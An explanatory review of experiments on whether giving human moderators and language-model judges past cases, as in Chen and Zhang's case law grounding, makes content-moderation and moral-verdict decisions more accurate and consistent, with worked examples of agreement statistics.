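# Do past cases make human and language-model decisions more consistent? The experimental evidence

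## Deciding by rules and deciding by past cases

Content moderators decide which posts and comments may stay on an online platform. Annotators label text as toxic or harmless to train classifiers, and language-model judges grade text or the answers of other models. These jobs require people, and now also language models, to make the same kind of judgement thousands of times, usually from written rules. In the common law, the legal tradition of England and the United States, courts also look at how earlier courts decided similar disputes. A past case that guides a new decision, together with its recorded decision, is called a precedent. A few experiments have tested whether precedents would also help different people or models outside the courtroom decide like cases alike, and as the community in question would have wanted.

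Even carefully written rules leave gaps. r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum whose users ask strangers to argue them out of an opinion, and its Rule 2 bans rudeness and hostility towards other users. The moderators' detailed guidelines for applying the rule cover edge cases such as "excessive passive-aggression". In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a tool that sends hard cases to a panel of moderators and tested it on real comments that users had reported under Rule 2. One comment called another user a Marxist. The volunteer judging it, a moderator from a different forum, could argue it both ways, because some people would not mind the label and others would take it as an insult. Two moderators could therefore both apply Rule 2 as written and disagree about whether to remove the comment.

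It is hard to say how often moderators disagree like this. Koshy and colleagues found only two earlier studies that measured it directly, by having moderators judge old comments from large discussion forums. In one, two moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments; in the other, on 13% of 134. The new judgements differed more often from what had actually happened to the comments, in 26% to 28% of cases. Five of the eight moderators whom Koshy and colleagues interviewed thought disagreement was rare, but the one from r/ChangeMyView added that moderators seldom learn of each other's decisions.

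Public moderation logs provide a much larger sample but less clear evidence. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit forums over five years. Disputed cases, in which at least two moderators (human or bot) took opposite actions, made up 13.5% of all actions. In one example, an automatic word filter removed a comment, a human moderator restored it, and a second human moderator removed it again. The 13.5% figure overstates disagreement between people, because 87% of the disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human, and only 8% began and ended with a human. It also misses some disagreement, because a dispute appears in the log only if a second moderator steps in. The forums had all volunteered to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial.

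Trolling accounted for almost 10% of the cases moderators disputed and 5% of those they did not. Harassment and brigading, where users of one forum descend on another, were also more common among the disputes, while few disputes concerned spam or formatting. Moderators can apply a rule about title length without interpretation, but a rule about trolling requires them to guess the writer's intent, and written guidance is weakest there. Language models also had more trouble with disputed cases. Alipour and colleagues gave six models, none of them among today's strongest, the forum's description and rules and asked whether each comment should stay. They scored the answers by macro-F1, an average over both decisions that is 1 for a perfect record and about 0.5 for random guessing on a balanced set. The best model reached 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without dispute and 0.51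 on cases that had divided them.

### Written principles and cases in AI training

AI developers face this problem too, because they train models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, an early version of this approach from 2022, people write a list of principles, a model compares answers by those principles, and the developers train on its judgments. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) says the method is attractive because a few principles replace tens of thousands of human labels, and because a developer can change a principle without teaching labellers a new policy. Anthropic, which has trained its Claude models with this method since 2023, at first used a list of standalone principles. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Claude generates training material from this document, including rankings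 of possible answers. Anthropic grants that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps some for high-stakes matters, but it objects that a model can apply them badly in situations that nobody foresaw.

An explained principle is still general language, and Caputo, a legal scholar, argues that general language gives limited guidance. A developer who tells a model to be "just" has told it very little about what to do in the next case. Constitutional AI researchers encountered this problem when they tried a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The results were surprisingly good, but the researchers acknowledge that such a principle leaves the interpretation to the model, and so to whatever was in its training text.

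In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues proposed supplementing principles with a store of cases, each with a judgement on which responses from an AI system would be appropriate. They developed the idea for legal advice. In one of their starting cases, taken from a Reddit forum, someone runs a mobile game company that has millions of American users, sells user data and shows advertisements, and asks what the legal strategy should be. Twenty legal experts in six workshops discussed which kinds of response would suit such questions, from a flat refusal to specific advice with facts. They also named the details their opinion depended on, such as whether minors play the games and whether the company operates in states with a privacy law. A language model then rewrites the case by varying one of these details. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect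 it independently, and in a third they collect it and share it with the company. Members of the public would then judge which responses fit each version.

Caputo would keep the principles and add human decisions that illustrate them, from as many cultural backgrounds as possible. People can honour the same value through opposite customs. For example, some worshippers show piety by covering the head and others by baring it. It is hard to write a definition of piety that covers both, but a varied set of examples might. The difficulty, which Caputo takes from the legal theorist Cass Sunstein, is that any two cases are alike and different in endlessly many ways, and past decisions alone do not settle which similarities matter. Feng and colleagues have experts pick the relevant dimensions. Caputo, who has since begun to work with the same research group, thinks this narrows the range of views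 too early and would leave the choice to public deliberation.

These are proposals, and when Caputo wrote, nobody had trained a language model on such a repository. But both rest on the claim that decisions become more predictable when the decider has suitable precedents at hand. Experimenters can test this without training anything, by giving the precedents to a person or a model at the moment of decision.

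### Case law grounding, step by step

Chen and Zhang (2023) turned this into a three-step procedure in *Case Law Grounding*. Their 2025 paper of the same title kept the steps, specified how to handle ties and empty selections, and tested the procedure on further communities.

Retrieval comes first. The community has a store of past cases with their decisions. An embedding model, which is a language model built for comparing texts, turns each case into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Software then compares the vector a of the new case with the vector b of each past case by cosine similarity,

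a · b / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 when the two point the same way, and returns the k most similar past cases. The number k is the retrieval window. In the 2025 study Chen and Zhang set it to 15. Since the vector covers the whole text, the measure also picks up likenesses that have no bearing on the decision. Two cases that mention the same place can come out as close neighbours, Chen and Zhang warn, while a more relevant case in different surroundings ends up further down the list.

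The judge, a person or a language model, then marks each retrieved case. A case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision on the new case. It "doesn't apply" if some critical difference undermines the argument for deciding the same way. People click a button under each case. In the 2025 version for models, a separate prompt presents each retrieved case with its past decision, and the model answers "relevant" or "not relevant". The judge doesn't have to justify any mark, because Chen and Zhang thought that full written arguments would take too much labour.

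The new case then receives the most common decision among the selected precedents. If two decisions tie, the procedure uses the one with the precedent closest to the new case. When the judge selects no precedents, Chen and Zhang treat this as a tie among all retrieved cases with zero votes each, so the decision of the closest retrieved case stands. The procedure has to return a decision, but this one is slightly odd because the judge has just marked that case as not applying.

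Chen and Zhang expect past cases to help because they give the judge a narrower question. They argue that judges have less room to apply their own standards of hostility when asked whether a comment is like an earlier one than when asked whether it is hostile. Anyone who objects to the outcome can also look up which precedents produced it. Sunstein's point about endless likenesses applies here, because a judge can still choose which resemblance to care about.

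An invented example shows both the mechanics and the remaining freedom. Suppose the new comment is "You're just a Marxist", and k is 5.

| Past comment | Similarity | Past decision | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a communist, why do I bother?" | 0.86 | remove | precedent |
| "As a Marxist myself, I'd disagree." | 0.84 | keep | doesn't apply |
| "Marxists have always argued this." | 0.81 | keep | doesn't apply |
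| "Spoken like a true fascist." | 0.77 | remove | precedent |
| "You sound like a libertarian." | 0.74 | keep | precedent |

The judge rejects the comment in which the writer applies the label to himself and the one that addresses nobody in particular. Three precedents remain, two with the decision "remove" and one with "keep", so the new comment is removed. If the judge had also rejected the fascist remark, the count would be one against one, and the comment would still be removed because the communist remark is the closer of the two. The result is the same if the judge selects no precedents, because the communist remark is also the closest case overall. A more relaxed judge, however, might find that only the libertarian remark resembles the new comment, and then the comment would stay up. When the retrieved cases include both decisions, a judge can reach either one by choosing which precedents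 to accept.

The precedents in this design are binding because a formula computes the final decision from the selected precedents. Precedents are non-binding when the judge sees past cases as examples and then decides freely. Chen and Zhang collected both kinds of decision from the same people. Each annotator marked the retrieved cases and then gave a personal verdict that did not have to follow from the marks, so they could compare each person's computed and free decisions on the same comment.

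The nearest-neighbour vote uses past cases without a judge. It takes the most common decision among the k most similar past cases. In the example, three of the five neighbours were left up, so the vote keeps the comment that the first judge removed. The vote is equivalent to case law grounding with every retrieved case selected, which is how Chen and Zhang computed it in 2025, with the closest case breaking ties. In 2023 they had counted a tie as a wrong answer. The vote is a baseline for everything that follows. If a judge with precedents does no better than the vote, the gain over written rules comes from the stored decisions and the retrieval software, not from the judge.

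The comparison with rules also needs some care, because an experiment that compares binding precedents with rules changes both what the judge reads and who or what makes the final decision. In Chen and Zhang's rule condition, which included no past cases, annotators saw a list of guidelines, ticked those they had applied and then gave their own decision. No formula can turn ticked rules into a verdict. Readers can use the non-binding verdicts to separate the effects of the two changes.

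### Three meanings of consistency

Researchers and moderators say they want consistent decisions, but they can mean different things by "consistent". Agreement is how often different deciders reach the same decision on the same case. Repeatability is how often one decider gives the same answer to a repeated case. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the one the study counts as correct. In 2023, Chen and Zhang treated accuracy and agreement as separate questions. In their 2025 study, they reported only accuracy, which was higher with binding precedents than with rules in most groups.

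Repeatability, agreement between judges and accuracy can differ widely. Five judges who always answer "keep" have perfect repeatability and agree with each other on every case. But if the moderators actually removed half of the comments, each judge is only 50% accurate and has let every insult through. Judges can also be repeatable without agreeing. A strict moderator and a lenient one may each give the same answer every time they see a comment, yet disagree on all the borderline ones.

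Accuracy does guarantee a certain amount of agreement. Take a choice between "keep" and "remove" and two judges who each match the target outcome on a share p of the cases. They can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the disagreement is at most 2(1 − p). Two judges with 90% accuracy disagree on no more than 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

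p² + (1 − p)².

If two judges choose between two options and their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time when each is 90% accurate, and 52% of the time, barely better than chance, when each is 60% accurate. High agreement doesn't show that judges are accurate, since judges who always answer "keep" agree on every case, however many they get wrong. If judges with 60% accuracy agree much more often than 52% of the time, they tend to get the same cases right and the same cases wrong. Precedents could have this effect too, since everyone who follows the same misleading past case will make the same error.

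A language model's repeatability depends partly on its settings. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Developers control this randomness through a parameter called temperature. Alipour and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which makes a model's answer nearly fixed, but this did not raise the scores of 0.61 and 0.51. Caputo mentions a broader argument for AI reviewers, that one model will apply a principle in much the same way across cases, whereas human reviewers bring different backgrounds and get tired. But a model that misread Rule 2 in the same way every time would also be predictable. The nearest-neighbour vote is perfectly repeatable too, as long as the stored cases stay the same.

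Accuracy depends on which outcome a study treats as correct. For comment moderation, Chen and Zhang used the moderators' actual decision. For toxicity ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, they used the average rating from a group of people with similar experience of toxic content, rounded to a whole number. Alipour and colleagues used the last action in the log, so when two moderators disagreed, the target was the view of whoever acted last. On average, that person had 51 days more experience than the colleague whose decision they reversed, which is some reason to trust the later decision, but not a strong one. Perfect accuracy is therefore an unreasonable standard for this kind of task. In the two studies that Koshy and colleagues cite, moderators' fresh judgements matched the recorded outcome only 72% to 74% of the time. The figure will differ between forums, but a judge who gets near it on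 comparable comments is doing about as well as a human moderator.

### Measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa

Raw agreement can mislead because raters sometimes agree by chance. If most comments are harmless and everyone mostly answers "keep", they will agree often even without reading closely. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement when several raters judge each case.

Let n raters judge each of N cases, and let nᵢⱼ be the number of raters who give case i the decision j. The agreement on case i is the share of rater pairs who made the same decision:

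Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The observed agreement P is the average of Pᵢ over all cases. For the agreement to expect by chance, let pⱼ be the share of all votes that went to decision j. Two votes drawn at random from the whole pool would match with probability

Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ².

Kappa is the agreement above chance, as a fraction of the most that there could have been:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

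It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level, and it turns negative when raters agree less often than chance would predict.

Suppose five people judge four comments, and the votes for "keep" and "remove" are 5–0, 4–1, 1–4 and 0–5. On the first comment all pairs agree, so P₁ = (5 × 4)/(5 × 4) = 1. On the second, the four people who voted "keep" agree with each other and the fifth agrees with nobody, which gives P₂ = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/20 = 0.6. The remaining two comments mirror these, with 0.6 and 1. The observed agreement is (1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.8. Ten of the twenty votes were "keep" and ten were "remove", so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and

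κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The moderators who disagreed on 23% of comments had a kappa of 0.46. Their raw agreement of 77% was nearly as high as the 80% in this example, but their votes leaned towards one decision. This raised the agreement expected by chance to about 57%, which lowered kappa.

Lopsided votes can produce stranger results. If the four comments had received votes of 5–0, 5–0, 5–0 and 4–1, the observed agreement would be 0.9. Chance agreement would be 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa would be about −0.05 because of one dissenting vote. For the five judges who always answer "keep", both P and Pₑ are 1, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. A low or negative kappa from a handful of cases may reflect the mix of cases more than disagreement among the raters, so it helps to know the raw votes as well.

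Kappa also doesn't use a target outcome. Suppose the forum's moderators had kept the first two comments in the worked example and removed the other two. Then 18 of the 20 votes would match the moderators' decisions, an accuracy of 90%. If every rater switched every vote, accuracy would fall to 10%, but kappa would still be 0.6.

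## Case law grounding with a language model as the judge

Chen and Zhang tested case law grounding with human annotators and also with language models. In the 2025 version, the model did only one step, which was marking each retrieved case with its recorded decision in view. Each new comment took fifteen separate requests, one per case, and the model couldn't see the other fourteen cases while marking one. The final decision came from a vote among the cases the model accepted, so the model never decided on the comment directly.

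In the rule condition, the model decides from a single request containing the new comment and the full list of guidelines. It goes through the rules and answers "keep" or "remove", or gives a number from 1 to 5 when the task is to rate toxicity. This puts the rule condition at a disadvantage, because a single misreading of the rules becomes the decision, while a majority over fifteen answers can still be right when a few of them are wrong. Chen and Zhang had no condition in which the model answered the rule question fifteen times and the majority decided, which would have shown how much the extra answers contribute.

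The wording of the prompts also matters. The procedure defines a precedent as a past case with "substantially similar" circumstances, but the prompts require only "some similarities". Nearly every retrieved case has some, because the software selects cases for their similarity. A model that took the instruction literally would accept all fifteen cases, which would make the procedure equivalent to the nearest-neighbour vote.

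On toxicity, the precedents also contained information that the rules lacked. The rules were a general list of signs of toxicity, while the precedents were past ratings from the same group whose average the model was trying to match. Those ratings show how the group uses the five-point scale. For example, if the group's averages seldom reach 5, the computed decision will seldom be 5 either. Some of the gain on this task may come from learning the scale, and adding a sentence about the group's usual ratings to the rules might have taught the model the same thing.

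In the 2023 version, Chen and Zhang instead put all the retrieved cases into one prompt, together with one or two worked examples of the whole procedure. The model compared each past case with the new one, counted the decisions in the cases it accepted as precedents, and then made the final decision itself. It was instructed to follow its precedents, and the worked examples showed it following the majority, but no formula forced it to.

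### Results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged 48 cases for each of two tasks. One task was to predict the moral verdicts of r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model was right on 62.5% of the posts when given the forum's guidelines and 87.5% when given past cases. The other task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from various forums, and the model was right on 70.8% with guidelines and 93.8% with past cases.

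In whole cases, correct verdicts rose from 30 to 42, and correct moderation decisions from 34 to 45. Treating the two conditions as independent samples gives a rough 95% interval of about 8 to 40 percentage points for either gain. An improvement is therefore likely, but the samples are so small that its size is quite uncertain.

The 2023 figures are nevertheless the best evidence that the model itself contributed something. Chen and Zhang chose cases where the nearest-neighbour vote was right no more than half the time, so a model that accepted every retrieved case should have done poorly. They counted ties as wrong, which makes the vote's score slightly too low, but ties alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 50% and 93.8%. Either GPT-3.5 was good at identifying which neighbours mattered, or it already had some information about the answers.

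For the 2025 paper, Chen and Zhang used GPT-4 Turbo, a later OpenAI model that newer ones have also long overtaken. They tested it on toxicity ratings for two groups of people, those who had been targeted by toxic posts and those who had only seen them, and on comment moderation in three forums, r/AmItheAsshole, r/Coronavirus and r/Games. Precedents raised its accuracy by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points in four of these five groups. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, the gain was 10.6 points and not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the larger gain in 2023, because the task then was to give moral verdicts on the forum's posts, not to moderate its comments.

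A preprint from December 2024 contains a larger test of the model, adding a sixth group of people who seldom see toxic posts and have never been targeted by them. Chen and Zhang had found no such annotators, but testing the model required only the group's past ratings. Across the six groups, the gains ranged from 9.2 to 30.0 points. Each group had around 100 held-out test cases. At that sample size, a difference between two independent samples has to reach roughly 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so gains of 9 or 10 points could reflect either a modest real effect or chance alone.

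### Does the gain carry over from people to models?

These models were more accurate with past cases than with rules on every task in all three versions. The results are not fully independent, because the 2024 and 2025 versions cover largely the same groups and each version used only one model. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that precedents clearly helped one newer moderation model but helped another much less.

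The size of the gain is another matter. For people, the gain in the table is the accuracy of the decisions computed from their marks minus the accuracy in the rule condition.

| Version | Task | Gain for people (points) | Gain for the model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | moral verdicts | 9.6 | 25.0 |
| 2023 | comment moderation | 10.9 | 22.9 |
| December 2024 | toxicity ratings | 16.1 and 19.7 | 20.8, 24.8 and 13.6 |
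| December 2024 | comment moderation | 23.3, 3.3 and 16.0 | 9.2, 13.3 and 30.0 |

In the 2023 study, the model gained more than twice as much from precedents as the annotators did. In the preprint the gains are closer in size, but people and the model don't seem to have gained most in the same forum. If Chen and Zhang list the three forums in the same order for both, people gained most (23.3 points) in the forum where the model gained least (9.2). A platform therefore couldn't assume that a model would improve as much as its human moderators did.

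One reason is that a gain depends on the starting point. In the 2025 discussion, Chen and Zhang report that people did slightly better than the model with rules, but that their accuracy did not differ significantly when both had precedents. So where the model gained more, much of the extra gain may reflect a worse starting point. The clearest example is r/Games, where the model did much worse with the guidelines than the annotators did. That forum has 27 rules with detailed descriptions, while the other two have around ten each. Chen and Zhang suspect that people grasp a long rulebook quickly, whereas the model struggled to find the rule that applied. The annotators also belonged to the forum and may have known its norms before reading the rules.

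Fatigue may have made people less accurate. With precedents, the model did slightly better than the annotators in r/AmItheAsshole. In many of the cases that only the model got right, the retrieved cases were long and complicated, and each annotator had to read fifteen of them per decision. Fatigue would be a reason to give fewer cases to people, but not to the model, which got each case in a fresh request.

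A community might also hope that the model decides better with precedents that its members have selected. Chen and Zhang came closest to testing this in 2023. They replaced the fixed worked examples in the prompt with one or two cases drawn at random from those that the human annotators had already judged. Five people had marked precedents among the cases retrieved for each example, and the prompt presented the two most popular choices as the correct precedents. In the rule condition, the prompt likewise presented the two rules that people had ticked most often. Chen and Zhang ran each condition five times with new random draws.

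With human-selected precedents, accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Chen and Zhang rightly call this inconclusive, since the model had been wrong on only 3 of 48 moderation cases and had almost no room to improve. With human-selected rules, accuracy fell. Their explanation is that people mark a rule as applying when they see it as relevant to the case, while the model may reach its answer first and cite rules for it afterwards.

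A simpler possible explanation is that the annotators hardly agreed on which precedents or rules applied. Fleiss' kappa for these choices was slightly below zero on both tasks. When five people agree no better than chance, their two most popular choices would teach the model little. The test was also indirect, because the human selections appeared only in the worked examples, and the model still had to choose among the retrieved cases for the case it was deciding. Giving the model only the precedents that people had selected for that case would have been a more informative test.

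### Accuracy without a measure of agreement

In these studies, precedents improved accuracy for both people and models. The 2023 study also found that precedents raised agreement between human annotators, whose median kappa on moderation went from −0.105 to 0.328. There is no such figure for models, because Chen and Zhang tested one model at a time. They left for future work the question of whether other models would become more consistent in the same way. They also did not report how repeatable the model's decisions were, and the main 2023 results come from a single run.

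Accuracy does limit disagreement. Two judges who each match the moderators on 93.8% of the comments can disagree on at most 12.5% of them. If each matched the moderators on only 70.8%, as GPT-3.5 did with rules, they could disagree on up to 58.3%. If another model had done as well with precedents, the two models would have had to agree on most comments, but nobody had shown that another model would do this well.

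Accuracy also limits how much the five runs with human-selected examples can have disagreed with each other. Each run had different worked examples, but accuracy with precedents stayed at least roughly as high as in the single run, so on average two runs can't have disagreed on much more than one moderation decision in eight. For moral verdicts, the limit is about one in four. Actual disagreement may have been much lower. Disagreement may also have been low with rules, because a model can repeat the same mistakes in every run. We can't tell whether precedents made the model more repeatable without the answers from each run.

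### Reddit posts in the training data

GPT-3.5 did suspiciously well in 2023. With rules alone, it was more accurate than the annotators were with precedents, at 62.5% against 59.2% on moral verdicts and 70.8% against 61.7% on moderation. With precedents, it matched the moderators' decisions on 93.8% of comments, compared with the 72% to 74% that human moderators reached in the two studies Koshy and colleagues cite. Those studies used comments from other forums, but it would still be surprising if an early chatbot could predict moderators' decisions so much better than other moderators can.

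Chen and Zhang think the model may have seen text from these communities during training, since both tasks use public Reddit posts and comments from before its training ended, but they don't expect it to have seen the decisions. That is a reasonable guess for moderation, because forums don't usually publish lists of what they kept and removed. It is less reasonable for moral verdicts, because commenters in r/AmItheAsshole write theirs right under the post, in standard abbreviations such as "NTA" for "not the asshole". The collection of posts they used also includes the final verdicts and dates from 2020.

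Later researchers have treated this as a serious problem. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) assumes that language models have been trained extensively on Reddit, including this forum, and may reproduce memorised patterns instead of reasoning about the dilemma. Its researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral story without the forum's jargon and structure, then asked the same model three times whether the result seemed to come from r/AmItheAsshole. They kept only the 7.2% of rewritten posts for which it never said yes. This shows that the source is hard to disguise. It doesn't prove that the verdicts leak, because a model can recognise the forum's kind of story without remembering the verdict on a particular one. Chen and Zhang didn't try to disguise the source, and even their rule condition told the model to answer "asshole" or "not the asshole".

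It's less clear that exposure to the data in training explains the gain. The same new case appeared in both conditions, so a memorised verdict could have helped in either. If GPT-3.5 had memorised most of the verdicts, it should also have scored far above 62.5% with the guidelines. Training exposure is therefore a better explanation for the model's high overall accuracy than for the difference between rules and precedents. It could still account for part of that difference, since past posts with their verdicts might trigger recall of memorised verdicts when a list of guidelines would not.

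Repeating Chen and Zhang's comparison on posts written after the model's training ended would remove most of the doubt, and it would not require a new procedure. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a later study of moral verdicts, used 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 to reduce overlap with training data.

### Choosing precedents with the decision in view

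Both versions showed the model the outcome of each past case before it classified the case as applicable or not. A model already biased towards an answer can therefore use the freedom seen in the Marxist example to accept only the precedents that support that answer. Putting each case in a separate request doesn't prevent this, because the same bias can affect all fifteen requests.

Only a unanimous set of retrieved cases would stop such a model, and unanimity among fifteen cases may be uncommon when the case is hard. If similarity were unrelated to outcome and the store were evenly split, all fifteen would share a decision about once in 16,000 cases. Decisions in similar cases are more alike than this assumes, so the true rate will be higher.

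Some general research suggests that language models resist evidence against a view they have already stated. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. GPT-5-mini, for instance, recognised that a new fact weakened the conclusion 95.4% of the time, but gave the right revised answer only 20.3% of the time. The bias was smaller in one model, Qwen3-32B, when it used extended thinking. These models had already given an answer, whereas Chen and Zhang never asked GPT-4 Turbo for one, so the bias may be weaker when a model only marks precedents.

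The accuracy results also count against the extreme version of this worry. If the model had used precedents only to justify the answer it would have given under the rules, it would have been about as accurate in both conditions, but in most groups it was much more accurate with precedents. However, its answer under the rules may not be the one it initially favoured. The 27 rules of r/Games could have led it away from a sound first impression, and precedents would then have helped simply by not changing that impression. Chen and Zhang didn't include a condition with neither rules nor past cases, which they would have needed to test this.

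Seeing a past decision can also make the model more likely to reach the same one. Yao (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave a newer model the same borderline request and the same three past cases, labelled either "deny" or "approve". The model approved the request in none of six runs with the "deny" labels and in all six with the "approve" labels. Chen and Zhang could have guarded against both effects by having the model mark each case before it saw the outcome, since the formula uses the recorded decisions only after the marking is finished.

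## Whether past cases must bind the decision or only inform it

A platform could drop the formula from case law grounding, show its moderators similar past cases and let them decide freely. Both of Chen and Zhang's studies with people tested this, using the verdicts that annotators gave freely after marking the past cases.

In the 2023 study, Chen and Zhang found that annotators were right less often when they decided freely than when the formula decided from their marks. The free verdicts were right 53.7% of the time on moral verdicts and 47.9% on comment moderation, compared with 59.2% and 61.7% for the computed ones. Other annotators, who had rules but no past cases, scored 49.6% on moral verdicts and 50.8% on comment moderation, so reading past cases without being bound by them helped a little on the first task and not at all on the second. Annotators also agreed with each other much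 less in their free verdicts than in the computed ones.

Five people judged each of the 48 comments, for a total of 240 moderation decisions. The formula got 148 of them right, and the same people, deciding freely, got 115 right. Since the only options were "keep" and "remove", people must have departed from the formula's decision at least 33 times, or in about one decision in seven, and they were wrong more often than right when they did.

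Chen and Zhang's explanation is that the formula keeps annotators' personal standards out of the last step. Pooling several marks may also help, as it may for models. Or people may simply have put their effort into the marking and rushed the verdict. They were crowd workers paid a fixed sum for six cases, whether or not their answers were right.

### A forum where free decisions did better

The 2025 results are more mixed. In four of the five groups, binding precedents raised accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 points over rules, while free decisions after reading the same cases did not differ significantly from the rule condition (p-values from 0.266 to 0.635). Chen and Zhang conclude that the binding matters.

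That is probably right for these groups, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Chen and Zhang compared each kind of decision with the rules but did not report a direct test between the two kinds. One difference can be statistically significant and another not, even when they are similar in size. The samples were also small. Only 35 people across three forums took part, and each judged ten comments, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from free use of the cases.

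In r/AmItheAsshole the result was reversed. Free decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than the rules (p = 0.020), while binding ones were only 3.3 points more accurate (p = 0.721). The same people were thus 16.7 points more accurate when they could depart from their own precedents. Dismissing this result as a fluke because it fails a strict correction for five comparisons, which requires a p-value of about 0.01, would also mean dismissing at least three of the four significant gains from binding precedents.

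Chen and Zhang suspect that the forum's long, detailed comments are the cause. The longer a comment is, the more irrelevant similarities the software can find, and even a relevant past case may have a decision that is wrong for the new one. Suppose moderators removed a long comment about a family quarrel because of a single insult near the end. Someone judging a similar comment without the insult can learn from the old case what the forum doesn't allow, and keep the new comment. The formula can only count the old case as a vote for removal or ignore it.

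Lawyers do this routinely when they argue that a precedent differs from the case at hand in a decisive way. It may help little with short comments that have one obvious feature, and the formula's protection against personal standards may matter more there. The studies suggest this division but don't establish it, because only one group had long cases. They also didn't test people who had both the written rules and the past cases, as a working moderator usually would.

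### Why the models did not get this test

Chen and Zhang collected no free verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo. A free verdict required the model to read all fifteen cases at once, and they report that they couldn't fit such a prompt into its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time. This is a little surprising, because OpenAI listed that window at 128,000 tokens, or about 300 pages. Researchers could certainly run the test on current models.

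GPT-3.5 wrote the final decision itself in 2023, but it was instructed to follow its precedents, so it is a poor example of a judge free to depart from them. Chen and Zhang could have checked how often its decision differed from the majority of the cases it had labelled as precedents, but they report no such count.

Later experiments let models decide freely. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a DeepSeek model was right on 79.9% of cases without precedents and on 93.8% after reading three correctly labelled ones. All three precedents had the same correct answer as the new case, so a majority vote of their labels would have been right every time.

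### Agreement without judgement

Binding precedents can make judges agree even if none of them thinks about the cases. Every judge takes a decision from the same small pool of recorded outcomes, so if most of those outcomes are the same, most of the judges' decisions will be too.

Let the software retrieve 15 cases, 11 with the decision "keep" and 4 with "remove", and let each judge pick three of them at random. There are 455 ways to choose three cases from 15. In 165 of them all three say "keep", and in another 55 × 4 = 220 two of the three do. "Keep" therefore wins with probability

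p = 385/455 = 0.846.

Two such judges reach the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.74. If the pool leans towards "keep" for half of the new cases and towards "remove" for the other half, agreement expected by chance is 0.5, and

κ = (0.74 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.48.

These judges haven't read a single comment. The result depends heavily on how lopsided the pool is:

| Split of the 15 cases | Majority outcome wins | Two random judges agree | Kappa |
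|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 7 | 55% | 51% | 0.01 |
| 11 to 4 | 85% | 74% | 0.48 |
| 13 to 2 | 97% | 94% | 0.89 |

Agreement between judges also depends on how many cases each one accepts. With the 11 to 4 split, kappa is 0.22 if each judge accepts one case and 0.72 if each accepts five. If every judge accepts all fifteen, kappa is 1, because they all reproduce the nearest-neighbour vote.

The annotators' median kappas in 2023, 0.131 on moral verdicts and 0.328 on moderation, were both below the 0.48 in this example. Their choices of precedents look a little like random picks, because the annotators agreed no better than chance on which cases applied but still agreed on outcomes more than people with rules did. The same people agreed less when they decided freely. These results fit the idea that the formula supplied much of the agreement.

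We can't tell how much of the agreement random picking would produce without knowing how the retrieved cases were split. Chen and Zhang chose hard cases, whose pools may have been close to even, and with an 8 to 7 split random picking produces almost no agreement. They could check this with their existing data by shuffling each annotator's marks among the retrieved cases and recomputing kappa. Any agreement above the shuffled figure would come from judgement.

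Mechanical agreement may still be useful to a community, because different moderators would more often treat users with similar comments the same way. But a higher kappa under binding precedents is not by itself evidence that people understood the community's norms any better.

The gain in accuracy is harder to explain by random picking. A judge who picks at random usually picks the majority outcome, and on these hard cases the nearest-neighbour vote was right no more than half the time. If the majority outcome is right for half the cases and random picking follows it 84.6% of the time, the judge is right on 0.5 × 0.846 + 0.5 × 0.154 = 50% of cases, and would be right equally often at any other rate of following the majority.

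The annotators' computed decisions did better than that on both tasks, so their marks must have contained some information about which neighbours to trust. Tied votes counted as wrong, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because relying on the single closest case can't produce a tie and was also right no more than half the time.

### What the judge adds to the nearest-neighbour vote

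People's marks improved on the vote by about 10 points on cases chosen to make the vote fail. They may help much less on ordinary cases, and could even do harm, because a judge has to be quite discerning to improve on a vote that is already good. A judge who overruled the vote at random one time in five would spoil as many decisions as they fixed if the vote were right half the time, so accuracy would stay at 50%. If the vote were right 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy would fall to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

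The 2025 study provides better evidence here because it drew its cases at random. Chen and Zhang plotted the accuracy of people and of GPT-4 Turbo for retrieval windows of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 cases, with reference curves for the nearest-neighbour vote and the best possible selection. The best possible selection counts as right whenever at least one retrieved case has the target outcome, since a perfect judge could have selected only that case.

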